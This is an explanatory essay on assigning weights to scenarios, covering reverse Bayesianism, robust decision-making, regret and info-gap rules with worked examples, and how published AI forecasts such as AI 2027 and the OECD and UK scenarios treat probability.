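Suppose the team now realises that governments might take over AI development and keep it secret, a future for which none of its four scenarios is a good guide. The team gives this new scenario 20%. Some of that can come from the catch-all, if the team has kept one. Otherwise it has to come from the four old scenarios. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes taking it from them in proportion to their weights. The team multiplies each weight by 0.8, so "accelerate" falls from 32% to 26% and "slow" from 19% to 15%, and the ratio between them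 stays the same. The rule is called "reverse" because Bayes' rule does the opposite when evidence rules a scenario out, sharing that scenario's probability among the rest in proportion to their weights.

An earlier version, *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010), uses the example of Columbus, who presumably considered sinking, turning back and reaching India, but could not have considered finding a new continent. If he thought reaching India was twice as likely as turning back, the rule implies that merely thinking of the continent should not have changed that ratio. The argument for the rule is that a new possibility gives a person no reason to change her preferences between bets on the old possibilities, supposing that one of them is true.

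Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that learning of a new possibility sometimes does give a person reason to change the relative weights of the old ones. In their example, a man sees his partner, who had said she was working late, enter his best friend's house. He concludes that the two are having an affair rather than just being friends. Someone then suggests a possibility he hadn't thought of, that they may be planning his surprise party. This makes an affair less likely relative to friendship.

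The AI team could be in the same position. Suppose it realises that developers may have trained their system on the answers to the software projects. It puts the chance of this at 30% in every scenario, and assumes that a system with the answers would certainly pass. The likelihood under "slow" then rises from 0.2 to

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44,

and the others rise in the same way. Recalculated from the original priors, "accelerate" gets 23% and "slow" gets 27%. "Accelerate" had been nearly twice as likely as "slow" and is now less likely, even though no new result has come in.

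A defender of the rule could split this into two steps, in which the team first adds the possibility without changing any ratios and then learns something from it. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step artificial because nothing prompts it. The dispute matters little for a planning team that has kept its original priors and likelihoods, because it can correct the likelihoods and redo the calculation.

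Mahtani (2021) raises a harder problem in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* by comparing two cases that seem to have the same structure. In the first, you hear singing in the shower of a flat and think it equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, his tenant. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. The landlord and Bob should both lose some probability to this other tenant but stay equally likely. In the second case, someone is about to toss a coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some coins have Stonehenge there instead. Heads should stay at 50%, and only the lion should lose probability.

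Each case begins with two possibilities at 50% and adds a third, so no rule based only on the earlier numbers can treat both correctly. The team has to decide which case it is in. Secret government projects are like the other tenant because they compete with everything already on the list. A second way for progress to accelerate, say through better chips instead of better software, may be more like Stonehenge. If the team already had both routes in mind when it gave "accelerate" 32%, it should divide that 32% between them and keep the other scenarios' probabilities the same.

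Philosophers haven't agreed on a general rule for revising probabilities when a new possibility comes to light. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) answers Mahtani by proposing that a person work out how the new possibility fits among the old ones before assigning probabilities. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, Pettigrew (2022) finds that arguments that agree on how to respond to new evidence support different rules for new possibilities. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend Karni's earlier theory to discoveries that also rule out an old possibility.

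The team must also decide how much evidence that arrived before a scenario was written should count in its favour. The food inspector was right to count her five positive tests in favour of contaminated strips. But a planner who writes a scenario to explain last year's surprises can make it fit them perfectly. If she counts that fit in full each time, she could keep replacing failed scenarios forever. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses the usual guarantee that beliefs will approach the truth. The paper proposes giving a new hypothesis no advantage from past data, so that it can gain weight only through its later predictions.

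That seems too strict for the inspector, who could easily have thought of contamination before she began, but about right for an elaborate story written afterwards. The inspector can also test a strip on clean food, and the planner can ask what her new scenario predicts for next year.

### Does the starting weight decide the result?

People who begin with different weights will end with different weights, so a sceptic may object that Bayes' rule only makes the prior look more rigorous. Suppose two forecasters accept the same likelihoods for the software indicator, but the first gives the four scenarios 40%, 40%, 15% and 5%, and the second gives them 5%, 15%, 40% and 40%. The table shows how far their weights on "accelerate" differ if a series of independent indicators of the same strength all appear.

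| Indicators seen | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 40% | 35 |
| 1 | 19% | 58% | 39 |
| 3 | 54% | 80% | 26 |
| 5 | 77% | 91% | 14 |
| 8 | 93% | 98% | 4 |

The first indicator widens the gap between the two forecasters' probabilities, although both move in the same direction. Bayes' rule multiplies both forecasters' odds between any two scenarios by the same amount, so the second forecaster's odds on "accelerate" against "slow" are always about 21 times the first's. Their probabilities converge only because both approach certainty. Eight indicators bring them close, but even if "accelerate" is true, the chance that all eight appear is only 0.8^8, or about 17%.

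The objection largely holds for a team with one or two indicators, but not for one with many independent indicators. Most scenario teams are closer to the first case and should expect their starting weights to matter for years. Even before two people converge, the exercise separates their disagreement about the starting weights from their disagreement about what the evidence means.

Some disagreements won't shrink no matter how much evidence arrives. Someone who gives a scenario a prior probability of zero will never raise it, because zero times any likelihood is zero. This is why the statistician Dennis Lindley advised against using 0 or 1 for anything except logical truths and falsehoods.

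The same evidence can even move people's probabilities apart if they disagree about how likely it is under each scenario. Suppose two forecasters each put 50% on "slow" and 50% on "accelerate", and an AI system then causes a serious accident. One thinks such an accident is three times as likely if progress is accelerating, because powerful systems are harder to control. The other thinks it is three times as likely if progress is slowing, because companies short of new ideas will release unreliable products. The first forecaster now gives "accelerate" 75%, and the second gives it 25%.

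The Forecasting Research Institute found a milder form of this in a study of people who were sceptical or concerned about extinction from AI. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the two groups mostly found different questions informative. Progress in making AI systems safe mattered most to the concerned group, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of harmful behaviour. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out that people who disagree often divide the problem up differently, so a shared list of questions may leave out what either of them thinks is important. Each could write their own list, then state likelihoods for the questions on the other's.

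## How can a plan be chosen when nobody agrees on the weights?

Two forecasters who draw opposite conclusions from the same AI accident may never agree on the weights. If both advise a hospital on protecting its computers from attack, the hospital still has to choose a plan, and it may be able to find one that both would accept.

Lempert and colleagues describe two orders in which analysts can work. In the usual one, "predict-then-act", experts estimate how likely each future is, and analysts then rank the plans by their expected results. In the other, "assess-risk-of-policy", analysts start with the plans, ask which futures would make a plan fail, and look for cheap ways to protect it. People consider probabilities at the end, when they judge the few risks that remain.

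Both approaches can use the same computer runs. Suppose analysts run a climate model several thousand times with randomly chosen inputs. In the first approach, they report the distribution of results, such as the chance of each temperature in 2100. In the second, they separate the runs in which a plan did badly from those in which it did well, and look for what the bad ones have in common.

Lempert and colleagues think predict-then-act works badly when people disagree deeply, because the experts' probabilities may be wrong and each side tends to believe the experts whose figures suit its own values. They also argue that this approach tempts analysts to understate the uncertainty by rewarding them for narrowing it, whereas starting from the plans rewards them for finding new ways the plans could fail. This is plausible, but they don't report a test of it. People can dispute a model that shows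 their favourite plan failing, just as they can dispute a probability.

They can still use probabilities. People may disagree about a probability statement that makes a claim about the world, such as that climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from doubling the CO₂ in the air) is more likely to be 2.5°C than 4.5°C. But some probability statements only compare policies, such as that policy A beats policy B if sensitivity is more likely to be above 3.5°C than below it. People can accept such a comparison whatever they believe about sensitivity.

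### Robust decision-making

RAND's best-known method of this kind is robust decision-making. It looks for a robust plan, one that does acceptably well across many scenarios even if it is best in none. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says that the aim is better decisions, not better predictions. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* presents the method as a cycle of four steps:

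1. The people involved agree on their goals, the plans open to them, the main uncertainties and a computer model that connects these.
2. Analysts run the model for each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, without claiming that any of them is likely.
3. A program searches the results for a simple set of conditions that separates the futures in which a plan fails from those in which it succeeds.
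4. Decision-makers compare what each plan costs with the protection it gives. If no plan is good enough, they design another and begin again.

The third step, called scenario discovery, produces scenarios from the analysis instead of using them as inputs. These scenarios have boundaries, which published scenarios usually lack, because each boundary lies where a plan stops working.

The program has to balance simplicity against accuracy. Suppose a plan fails in 120 of 200 runs, and rainfall drops by more than 10% in 100 runs, of which 90 are failures (invented figures). The description "rainfall drops by more than 10%" then covers three quarters of the failures, and 90% of the runs it covers are failures. Adding a second condition might raise that percentage, but the description would probably cover fewer of the failures.

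### A water plan in California

In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in Southern California planned to use 75% more groundwater and over six times as much recycled wastewater by 2025. It had not considered how climate change might affect its plan. RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes how researchers tested the plan.

The study combined projections from 21 climate models with different assumptions about urban growth, groundwater and the price of imported water. The plan did well if the climate stayed the same or became wetter, so the study focused on 200 scenarios with less rain. It counted a scenario as a failure if supplying water and covering shortages over 35 years would cost more than $3.75 billion. That limit was within 20% of what the agency would pay if all its assumptions held.

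| Plan | Failures in 200 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Existing plan, never changed | Nearly 120 |
| Existing plan, with more measures if reserves shrink | About 30 |
| All the extra measures now | Almost none |

Under the second plan, the agency would monitor its average water reserve over five years. If the reserve fell below a set level, the agency would use water more efficiently and capture more storm water. This way, it could avoid most of the failures without deciding in advance how dry the future would be.

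The unchanged plan was likely to become very expensive only if three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change greatly reduced imports, and less water seeped into the local groundwater basin. People who disagreed about the region's future could therefore focus on those three conditions.

These results come from a model, and the institute that developed the method reported them. The 120 failures in 200 scenarios don't mean a 60% chance of failure, partly because the researchers left out the wetter futures. The agency was fortunate that many local measures cost less than importing water, so protecting itself would save money. The main drawbacks of acting early were the demands on staff time and political goodwill.

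### One cost table under several rules

Suppose a hospital group is deciding how to defend its computers over the next five years. During that time, AI's ability to break into them could improve slowly, at a medium rate or fast. The group can replace all its old equipment now (Prepare), do nothing until attacks increase (Wait), or replace the most exposed equipment and keep offline copies of its records (Hedge). The table shows invented costs in millions of pounds, including any damage from attacks.

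| Plan | Slow | Medium | Fast | Worst cost | Largest regret | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 5 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 21.7 |
| Hedge | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 8 | 9 |

The statistician Abraham Wald's worst-case rule chooses the plan whose highest cost is lowest, which here is Prepare. Leonard Savage's regret rule calculates how much more each plan costs than the cheapest plan in the same scenario, and chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Hedge's largest regret is £8 million, because if progress is fast it costs £18 million and Prepare costs £10 million. The other two plans have larger maximum regrets, so the rule chooses Hedge. Equal weights also favour Hedge.

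A rule from the economist Leonid Hurwicz takes a weighted average of each plan's best and worst costs, with more weight on the best cost if the managers are more optimistic. The rule selects Hedge if the best cost gets between 53% and 93% of the weight, Prepare if it gets less, and Wait if it gets more. Another rule selects the plan that is cheapest in the most scenarios, which is Wait. Each plan is therefore selected under at least one rule, and managers who disagree about the weights may also disagree about which rule to use.

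The worst-case rule compares only each plan's highest cost. If Hedge cost nothing in the slow and medium scenarios and £10.1 million in the fast one, the rule would still choose Prepare, which would save £100,000 in the fast scenario only.

The regret rule's choice depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose a contractor offers a fourth plan that costs £20 million if progress is slow or medium but only £2 million if it is fast. The largest regret is now £16 million for Hedge, £10 million for Prepare and £20 million for the new plan. Adding the new plan switches the rule's choice from Hedge to Prepare, even though the new plan itself ranks third.

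With equal weights, the choice of plan can depend on how the scenarios are divided. If the managers split "fast" into two versions with the same costs, the average for Hedge rises to £11.25 million and Prepare has the lowest average cost. The split doesn't affect the worst-case and regret rules, since it creates no new costs.

### How likely must "fast" be?

Instead of choosing a rule, the managers can ask what they would have to believe for each plan to be the cheapest on average. Suppose they agree that the medium scenario has a 30% chance, but not on how to divide the other 70%. If f is the chance of fast progress, the slow scenario gets 0.7 – f, and the average costs are

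Prepare: 10,

Wait: 0 × (0.7 – f) + 5 × 0.3 + 60f = 1.5 + 60f,

Hedge: 3 × (0.7 – f) + 6 × 0.3 + 18f = 3.9 + 15f.

Hedge costs less than Wait when f is above 2.4/45, or about 5%, and less than Prepare when f is below 6.1/15, or about 41%. If one adviser puts the probability of fast progress at 10% and another puts it at 35%, both can recommend Hedge without resolving their disagreement.

As long as every manager puts the chance of fast progress between about 7% and 33%, Hedge is the cheapest plan on average, however they each divide the remaining probability between the slow and medium scenarios.

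Rough weights won't settle every dispute. An adviser who gives fast progress a 2% chance should prefer Wait, and one who gives it 60% should prefer Prepare. But the advisers can calculate how much each would expect to lose by compromising on Hedge. The first would expect it to cost £1.5 million more than Wait. The second would expect it to cost £2.9 million more than Prepare, but £24.6 million less than Wait. Both might well accept Hedge on those terms.

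Lempert and colleagues similarly chart results from an earlier study of climate policy, showing how likely severe climate damage and large swings in the climate would have to be before some other policy beat the robust one. The other uncertainties in the study had little effect on the choice between policies, so policymakers could concentrate on those two.

Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to the Port of Los Angeles in *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*. When the port next upgraded a container terminal, it could also protect the terminal against flooding, for an assumed 1% of the cost of the upgrade. Without that protection, frequent floods might force the port to upgrade again early and scrap a terminal that still had value. The researchers first asked in which futures protection would pay for itself, and then whether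 those futures were likely enough to justify the expense.

In their model, the cost of upgrading early, as a share of the full upgrade cost, is

e^(–0.05τ) × (L – τ)/L,

where L is the terminal's lifetime in years and τ is the number of years until floods become intolerable. The first part discounts future costs by 5% a year, and the second is the share of the terminal's value that remains. As an illustration, take a terminal that would last 50 years. If floods force an upgrade after 30 years, the cost is about 8.9%, so paying 1% for protection is worthwhile if that future has a chance above 1/8.9, or about 11%. If the floods come after 45 years, the cost is barely more than 1%, and protection is worthwhile only if they are almost certain. The port could therefore ask its scientists about a specific range of dates instead of a whole distribution of sea levels.

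Sriver and colleagues also ran a full probabilistic analysis, which gave similar investment advice for several idealised sea-level projections. In this simplified case, starting from the plan made little difference to the advice, but it showed the decision-makers what would have to be true for protection to be worth its cost, and how confident scientists were about each part of the answer.

### Do these methods avoid probabilities?

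These methods don't require people to agree on precise weights, but people still have to judge likelihood, for example when they decide which futures to test.

The hospital's managers use the worst-case rule without stating probabilities, but someone has already decided to include fast progress in the list of scenarios. If they drop it as implausible, the plans' highest costs become 10, 5 and 6, and the rule's choice changes from Prepare to Wait. As long as a scenario is on the list, it can decide the choice whether its chance is 1% or 50%. A manager who instead wanted the lowest average cost would choose Prepare only if she gave fast progress at least a one-third chance.

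Choosing a range involves the same kind of judgement. Sriver and colleagues treated the speed of a sudden rise in sea level as deeply uncertain and tested values from 0 to 30 millimetres a year. They did not have to say how likely 10 was compared with 20, but by stopping at 30 they gave 40 no weight.

The choice also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. If the hospital accepts any cost up to £12 million, only Prepare passes in all three scenarios. If it raises the limit to £20 million, Hedge passes too, and is cheaper than Prepare in two of the three. The number of failures in the Californian study also depended on its $3.75 billion limit. Comparing plans by their number of failures gives all 200 scenarios equal weight, so adding more very dry ones would probably have made the unchanged plan look worse.

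Lempert and colleagues accept much of this. They say analysts choose the models, ranges and plans, and may be influenced by their own view of what is politically possible. They call the approach more subjective in many respects than predict-then-act, because people must explicitly decide which futures they will remain vulnerable to. But they argue that it is more useful, and they advise reviewers to ask which plausible models, values and plans the analysts left out.

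That defence seems reasonable because the judgements are often easier to make. A manager who can't choose between 15% and 30% for fast progress may still be sure that it deserves testing. But the method needs no probabilities only in the sense that nobody has to write one down at the start.

### Information-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed another method, information-gap theory. An information gap is the difference between what people know and what they need to know to decide well. In *Introduction to Quantitative Info-Gap Decision Theory*, Ben-Haim (2026) recommends the method especially when probability distributions are unavailable or highly uncertain. According to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, the method grew out of work on mechanical reliability. An analyst uses it to ask how wrong the data and models can be before a plan stops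 giving an adequate result, and whether the plan can take advantage of pleasant surprises.

Suppose the hospital's best estimate is a 10% chance of fast progress, with medium still at 30%, and it wants an average cost of at most £8 million. Hedge meets that limit until the chance of fast progress reaches about 27%, so the estimate can be 17 percentage points too low. Wait meets it only if the estimate is less than one point too low, and Prepare exceeds it even if the estimate is right. If the hospital accepts £12 million, Prepare meets the limit however wrong the estimate is, while Hedge meets it for errors of up to 44 points. On the second question, only Wait could bring the average cost below £2 million, if fast progress had almost no chance.

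The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised the theory for years. Sniedovich (2010) argues that its robustness test is a simple version of Wald's worst-case rule, because it looks for the worst result within some distance of the estimate. He also objects that the test is local, working outwards from one estimate, although the theory is meant for cases in which that estimate may be badly wrong. He continued the dispute in *Review 2-2022* (2022), a critique of a chapter Ben-Haim published in 2019.

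The example shows why the second objection matters. If the hospital had started from 40% instead of 10%, all three plans would have exceeded £8 million even with no allowance for error. If nobody trusts the 10%, there is little reason to focus on figures near it. The method seems better suited to testing a fairly good estimate, as engineers often need to do. Even then, someone has to judge whether an error of 17 points is likely.

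### When these methods fail

The hospital's advisers could agree because Hedge was on the list. Without it, Wait is cheaper than Prepare on average if

1.5 + 60f < 10,

which means a chance of fast progress below about 14%. The adviser who says 10% now wants to wait, and the one who says 35% wants to prepare. They can't avoid arguing about the weight any longer. Lempert and colleagues say that predict-then-act is probably more useful when there are few chances to hedge against several dangers at once, or when science can define the limits of the problem rigorously.

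The worst case can also depend on who drew up the list. Sriver and colleagues report that the highest sea-level projections for 2100 have varied greatly between assessments. Researchers choose different emission scenarios, allow for different amounts of uncertainty within their models, and disagree about how ice sheets behave. A port can become overconfident if its worst case is too mild, or waste money if it is too severe.

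Adding disasters can also make the worst-case rule useless. If the hospital includes a future in which every plan costs £100 million, all three have the same highest cost and the rule can't rank them. The regret rule still selects Hedge, because the plans all cost the same in the new scenario and so it adds no regret to any of them.

Threshold probabilities also depend on the cost estimates. If waiting would cause £60 million of damage in the fast scenario, Hedge beats Wait when the chance of fast progress is above about 5%. The threshold is 16% if the damage is £30 million and under 1% if it is £300 million. An adviser who gives fast progress a 10% chance would therefore choose Wait at the lowest damage figure and Hedge at the other two. If the managers disagree about the damage as well, they should calculate the threshold for each estimate before arguing about the probability.

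## What probabilities do published AI scenarios carry?

Most of the AI scenarios that governments and forecasters have published carry no probabilities, so the hospital's managers can rarely take a probability of fast AI progress from them. When forecasters do give numbers, they usually give them for the date of a milestone, such as when AI will be able to do all of a company's programming.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), one of the best-known AI scenarios, is a single long story. It follows a fictional company from unreliable AI assistants in mid-2025 to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, by the end of 2027. Much of the same team later wrote *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a story about how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence until 2040.

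Official bodies have mostly preferred sets of scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives Britain's ministries five. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which reviews the evidence for governments, gives a range instead of a set. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the four-scenario paper contributed to the Safety Report, so agreement between them isn't independent evidence.

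| Publication | Purpose | Scenarios | Treatment of likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | To predict as accurately as possible | One story with two endings | Probability distributions for milestone dates, in separate forecasts |
| OECD paper | To help governments prepare | Four, with eight variants | No probabilities; all "plausible" |
| UK scenarios | To test British policies | Five, in three groups | "Outside the scope" |
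| International AI Safety Report | To review the evidence | A range from slowing to rapidly accelerating progress | Treats the whole range as plausible |
| AI 2040 | To recommend a plan | One story | "Plausible enough to aim for" |

### Official scenarios without weights

In the OECD's four scenarios, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If it stalls, AI systems in 2030 can quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but they make mistakes and need a lot of help. If it continues, they can do many professional tasks that take people a month. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at thinking tasks in general.

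Hobbs and colleagues don't assign probabilities to their four scenarios because they consider the uncertainty too great. They also warn that the scenarios don't cover every plausible future and that one could turn into another. For example, AI might advance quickly until 2027 and then plateau.

However, they asked nine specialists what they expected. The specialists mostly described performance that fits "slows" or "continues", although all of them thought a wide range was plausible and had little confidence in their predictions. Their answers roughly rank the scenarios. A reader who gave each scenario 25% would put half the weight on the two outcomes that the specialists didn't expect.

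The Government Office for Science chose its scenarios for variety. For its first set, in 2023, it took five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. Its team discarded the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The office updated the set in 2026 by the same method, with a sixth uncertainty. Progress slows in two of the new scenarios, continues in two and takes off in one. These counts reflect what policymakers might learn from, so they don't imply a 20% chance of take-off.

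The office says that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will contain elements of each, so anyone who wanted to weight them would first have to redefine them. The office also left out any action by the British government, so that departments could test policies against the scenarios. Any weights would therefore be conditional on the government taking no new action.

The office argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty, yet it judges the likelihood of several developments that its scenarios have in common. It expects AI capabilities to keep increasing and a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, and it says AI systems will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030.

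The British scenarios conflict with the OECD's on one point. Hobbs and colleagues think progress could plateau at roughly the level of late 2025, while the British set has no such scenario. An official deciding whether to sign a ten-year contract for today's AI systems would want to know how likely a plateau is, but Hobbs and colleagues call it only "plausible" and the British publication doesn't discuss it.

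### The forecasts behind AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues call their scenario, AI 2027, a best guess. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and wrote it again the same way. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The first ending is a race to superintelligence. They added a more hopeful ending, a slowdown, that starts from roughly the same premises.

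In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, accepts that so much detail makes a story less likely to come true, but thinks the detail is worthwhile because it gives people specific hypotheses to examine.

The probabilities are in supplements to the story. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimate when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer and is cheap enough to run in 30 times as many copies as the company has human research engineers. They used two models, then gave an overall judgement that allowed for factors the models left out, such as geopolitics. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also took part. The table shows their medians in April 2025, with 80% intervals in brackets.

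| Basis | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in the length of tasks AI can do | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | |
| Progress on a test of AI research, plus remaining gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Jurkovic's overall judgement is that there is a 50% chance the superhuman coder arrives by his median date in 2028, a 40% chance it arrives between then and 2040, and a 10% chance it arrives later or never. A planner could turn a forecast like this into weights by writing one scenario for each period and giving it that period's probability.

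The forecasts also limit how likely the published story can be. In AI 2027, the superhuman coder arrives in early 2027. Lifland's median was 2030, so he gave that step, and therefore the whole story, less than an even chance of happening on schedule. The distributions don't cover the rest of the plot, including which of the two endings is more likely.

### Three curves, and what the critics found

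One part of the task-length model is a small set of weighted scenarios. METR, an American research organisation, measures an AI system's "time horizon", which is the length of task the system can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In early 2025 the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was about 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that it was doubling every 4.5 months, and considered three ways the trend could continue.

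Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years on METR's tasks. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, or

log₂(80,000) ≈ 16.3 doublings.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 – 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1 months.

The table applies his middle estimates to all three curves. It leaves out AI's contribution to AI research, which would make the dates earlier, and the time needed to make the system cheap and fast.

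| Each doubling takes | Lifland's weight | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 45% | 37 months | Spring 2028 |
| The same time | 45% | 73 months | Spring 2031 |
| 10% more time than the last | 10% | 168 months | Early 2039 |

These are close to the OECD's "accelerates", "continues" and "slows" scenarios. Lifland assigned probabilities to them almost a year before Hobbs and colleagues declined to do so, though he had no curve for a plateau.

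On the first curve, 0.9^n approaches zero as n grows and the total time approaches 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2028. The starting point hardly matters on this curve. If the best horizon in 2025 had been 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, the superhuman coder would have come less than four months later, compared with more than two years later under steady doubling.

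Critics, including the blogger titotal, objected that such an influential assumption was too easy to miss. Lifland agreed that it might deserve more prominence but pointed out that he had not hidden it. He and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They did not accept that the criticisms overturned their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

That defence works for "a serious possibility", which could mean 15%, but less well for the models' medians. In May 2025, Lifland revised both models after feedback, which moved one median from 2027 to 2029 and the other from 2028 to 2030.

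In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic also reported a bug in the second model, which assumed that AI would increasingly speed up research on the way to the superhuman coder. In their example, the speed-up rises from 1.1 times to 8.5 times and should be about 1.9 times at the halfway point, but the code gave 3.1. The mistake shifted the model's median by about nine months. They added that the forecast relies heavily on intuition because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

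Hobbs and colleagues used the same 10% for "accelerates" and called it relatively arbitrary. By their figures, AI reaches the level described in that scenario in 2027 if each doubling is 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if each is 3% faster, and in 2037 if doublings never speed up. Much of the difference between "continues" and "accelerates" is therefore in when AI reaches that level.

### How people read the date

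When Kokotajlo began drafting "AI 2027" in January 2024, his median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do what people can) was 2027. By publication his median had moved to 2028, but the date in the story stayed the same. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been the year they thought most likely, though their medians were somewhat later.

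The note didn't prevent confusion. When the group released a new model, The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, responded with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which says several newspapers wrongly implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Some also compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the medians in the new one, or mistook Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's. The group lists its authors' median dates for AGI.

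| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland's median has moved by less than four years since publication, but a reader who compared his latest figure with the story's 2027 would see a delay of about eight years. The group admits it did not report its old medians very prominently. A headline such as "about an even chance by 2028, according to the lead author" would have been harder to misread.

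The table also shows that two authors' forecasts were 11 years apart when they started writing, which readers could not tell from the story.

AI 2040 could cause a different misunderstanding, because the year in its title makes it look like a forecast. Kokotajlo and Larsen present it as what should happen. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted. A government would need two probabilities for the plan rather than one: the chance that the other side would cooperate, and the chance that the plan would work if it did.

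### Panels that give numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study of conditional trees, also surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In its April and May 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

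These dates are easy to misquote because they are conditional. An 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with half of that chance falling by 2050, gives only

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

by 2050. The experts' median without the condition is therefore later, though figures combined from different people's medians are only approximate.

The panel's date and Kokotajlo's differ by about two decades, which may partly reflect different definitions of AGI. The institute's researchers have said that recent results on standard tests suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. That is a reason to move towards the earlier dates, but it doesn't show how far, because an expert can underestimate next year's test scores and still be right about 2050.

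A single forecaster can also assign a probability to someone else's scenario. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates that prediction in a form people can score and gives it about a 6% chance. It also calls for predictions about intermediate steps, so that people can judge progress before the deadline.

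### Grading the early steps

AI 2027 has many such steps. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each quantity, it calculated how fast reality had moved relative to the scenario. It concluded that progress was roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most predictions without numbers were on track.

The 65% figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within categories first, which gave 58–66%. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. They preferred the categories because they were less uncertain about computing power than about what AI would be able to do with it. That is a sensible reason, but the choice would be more credible if they had made it before seeing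 the results.

They may also have graded one item too harshly. AI 2027 included an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. METR then published a trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers slower. The AI Futures Project later said that its starting estimate had been too high, which partly explains why actual progress seemed to lag behind the scenario.

In July 2026, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) again compared real progress with the story and put it at about 70–90% of the story's pace. Stretching the story's calendar, starting from April 2025, shows what these figures would mean if the pace stayed constant.

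| Pace | Take-off begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| As in AI 2027 | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 70% | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo expect the pace to slow because spending on computing power and the number of researchers will grow more slowly. With that adjustment, the 65% figure puts take-off between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

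Their personal forecasts are provisional and have moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and that Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount. An automated coder exists when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

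### What early success says about the ending

Matching the story's first year is weaker evidence for its ending than it may appear, because many other futures begin in the same way. Suppose a story makes ten independent predictions for its first year. Each has a 90% chance of coming true if AI is heading for a rapid take-off and an 85% chance if progress is going to stay gradual. If all ten come true, the odds on take-off rise by a factor of

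(0.90 ÷ 0.85)^10 ≈ 1.8.

Someone who began at 20% would move to about 31%. These figures are invented, and ten predictions with shared causes would count for less.

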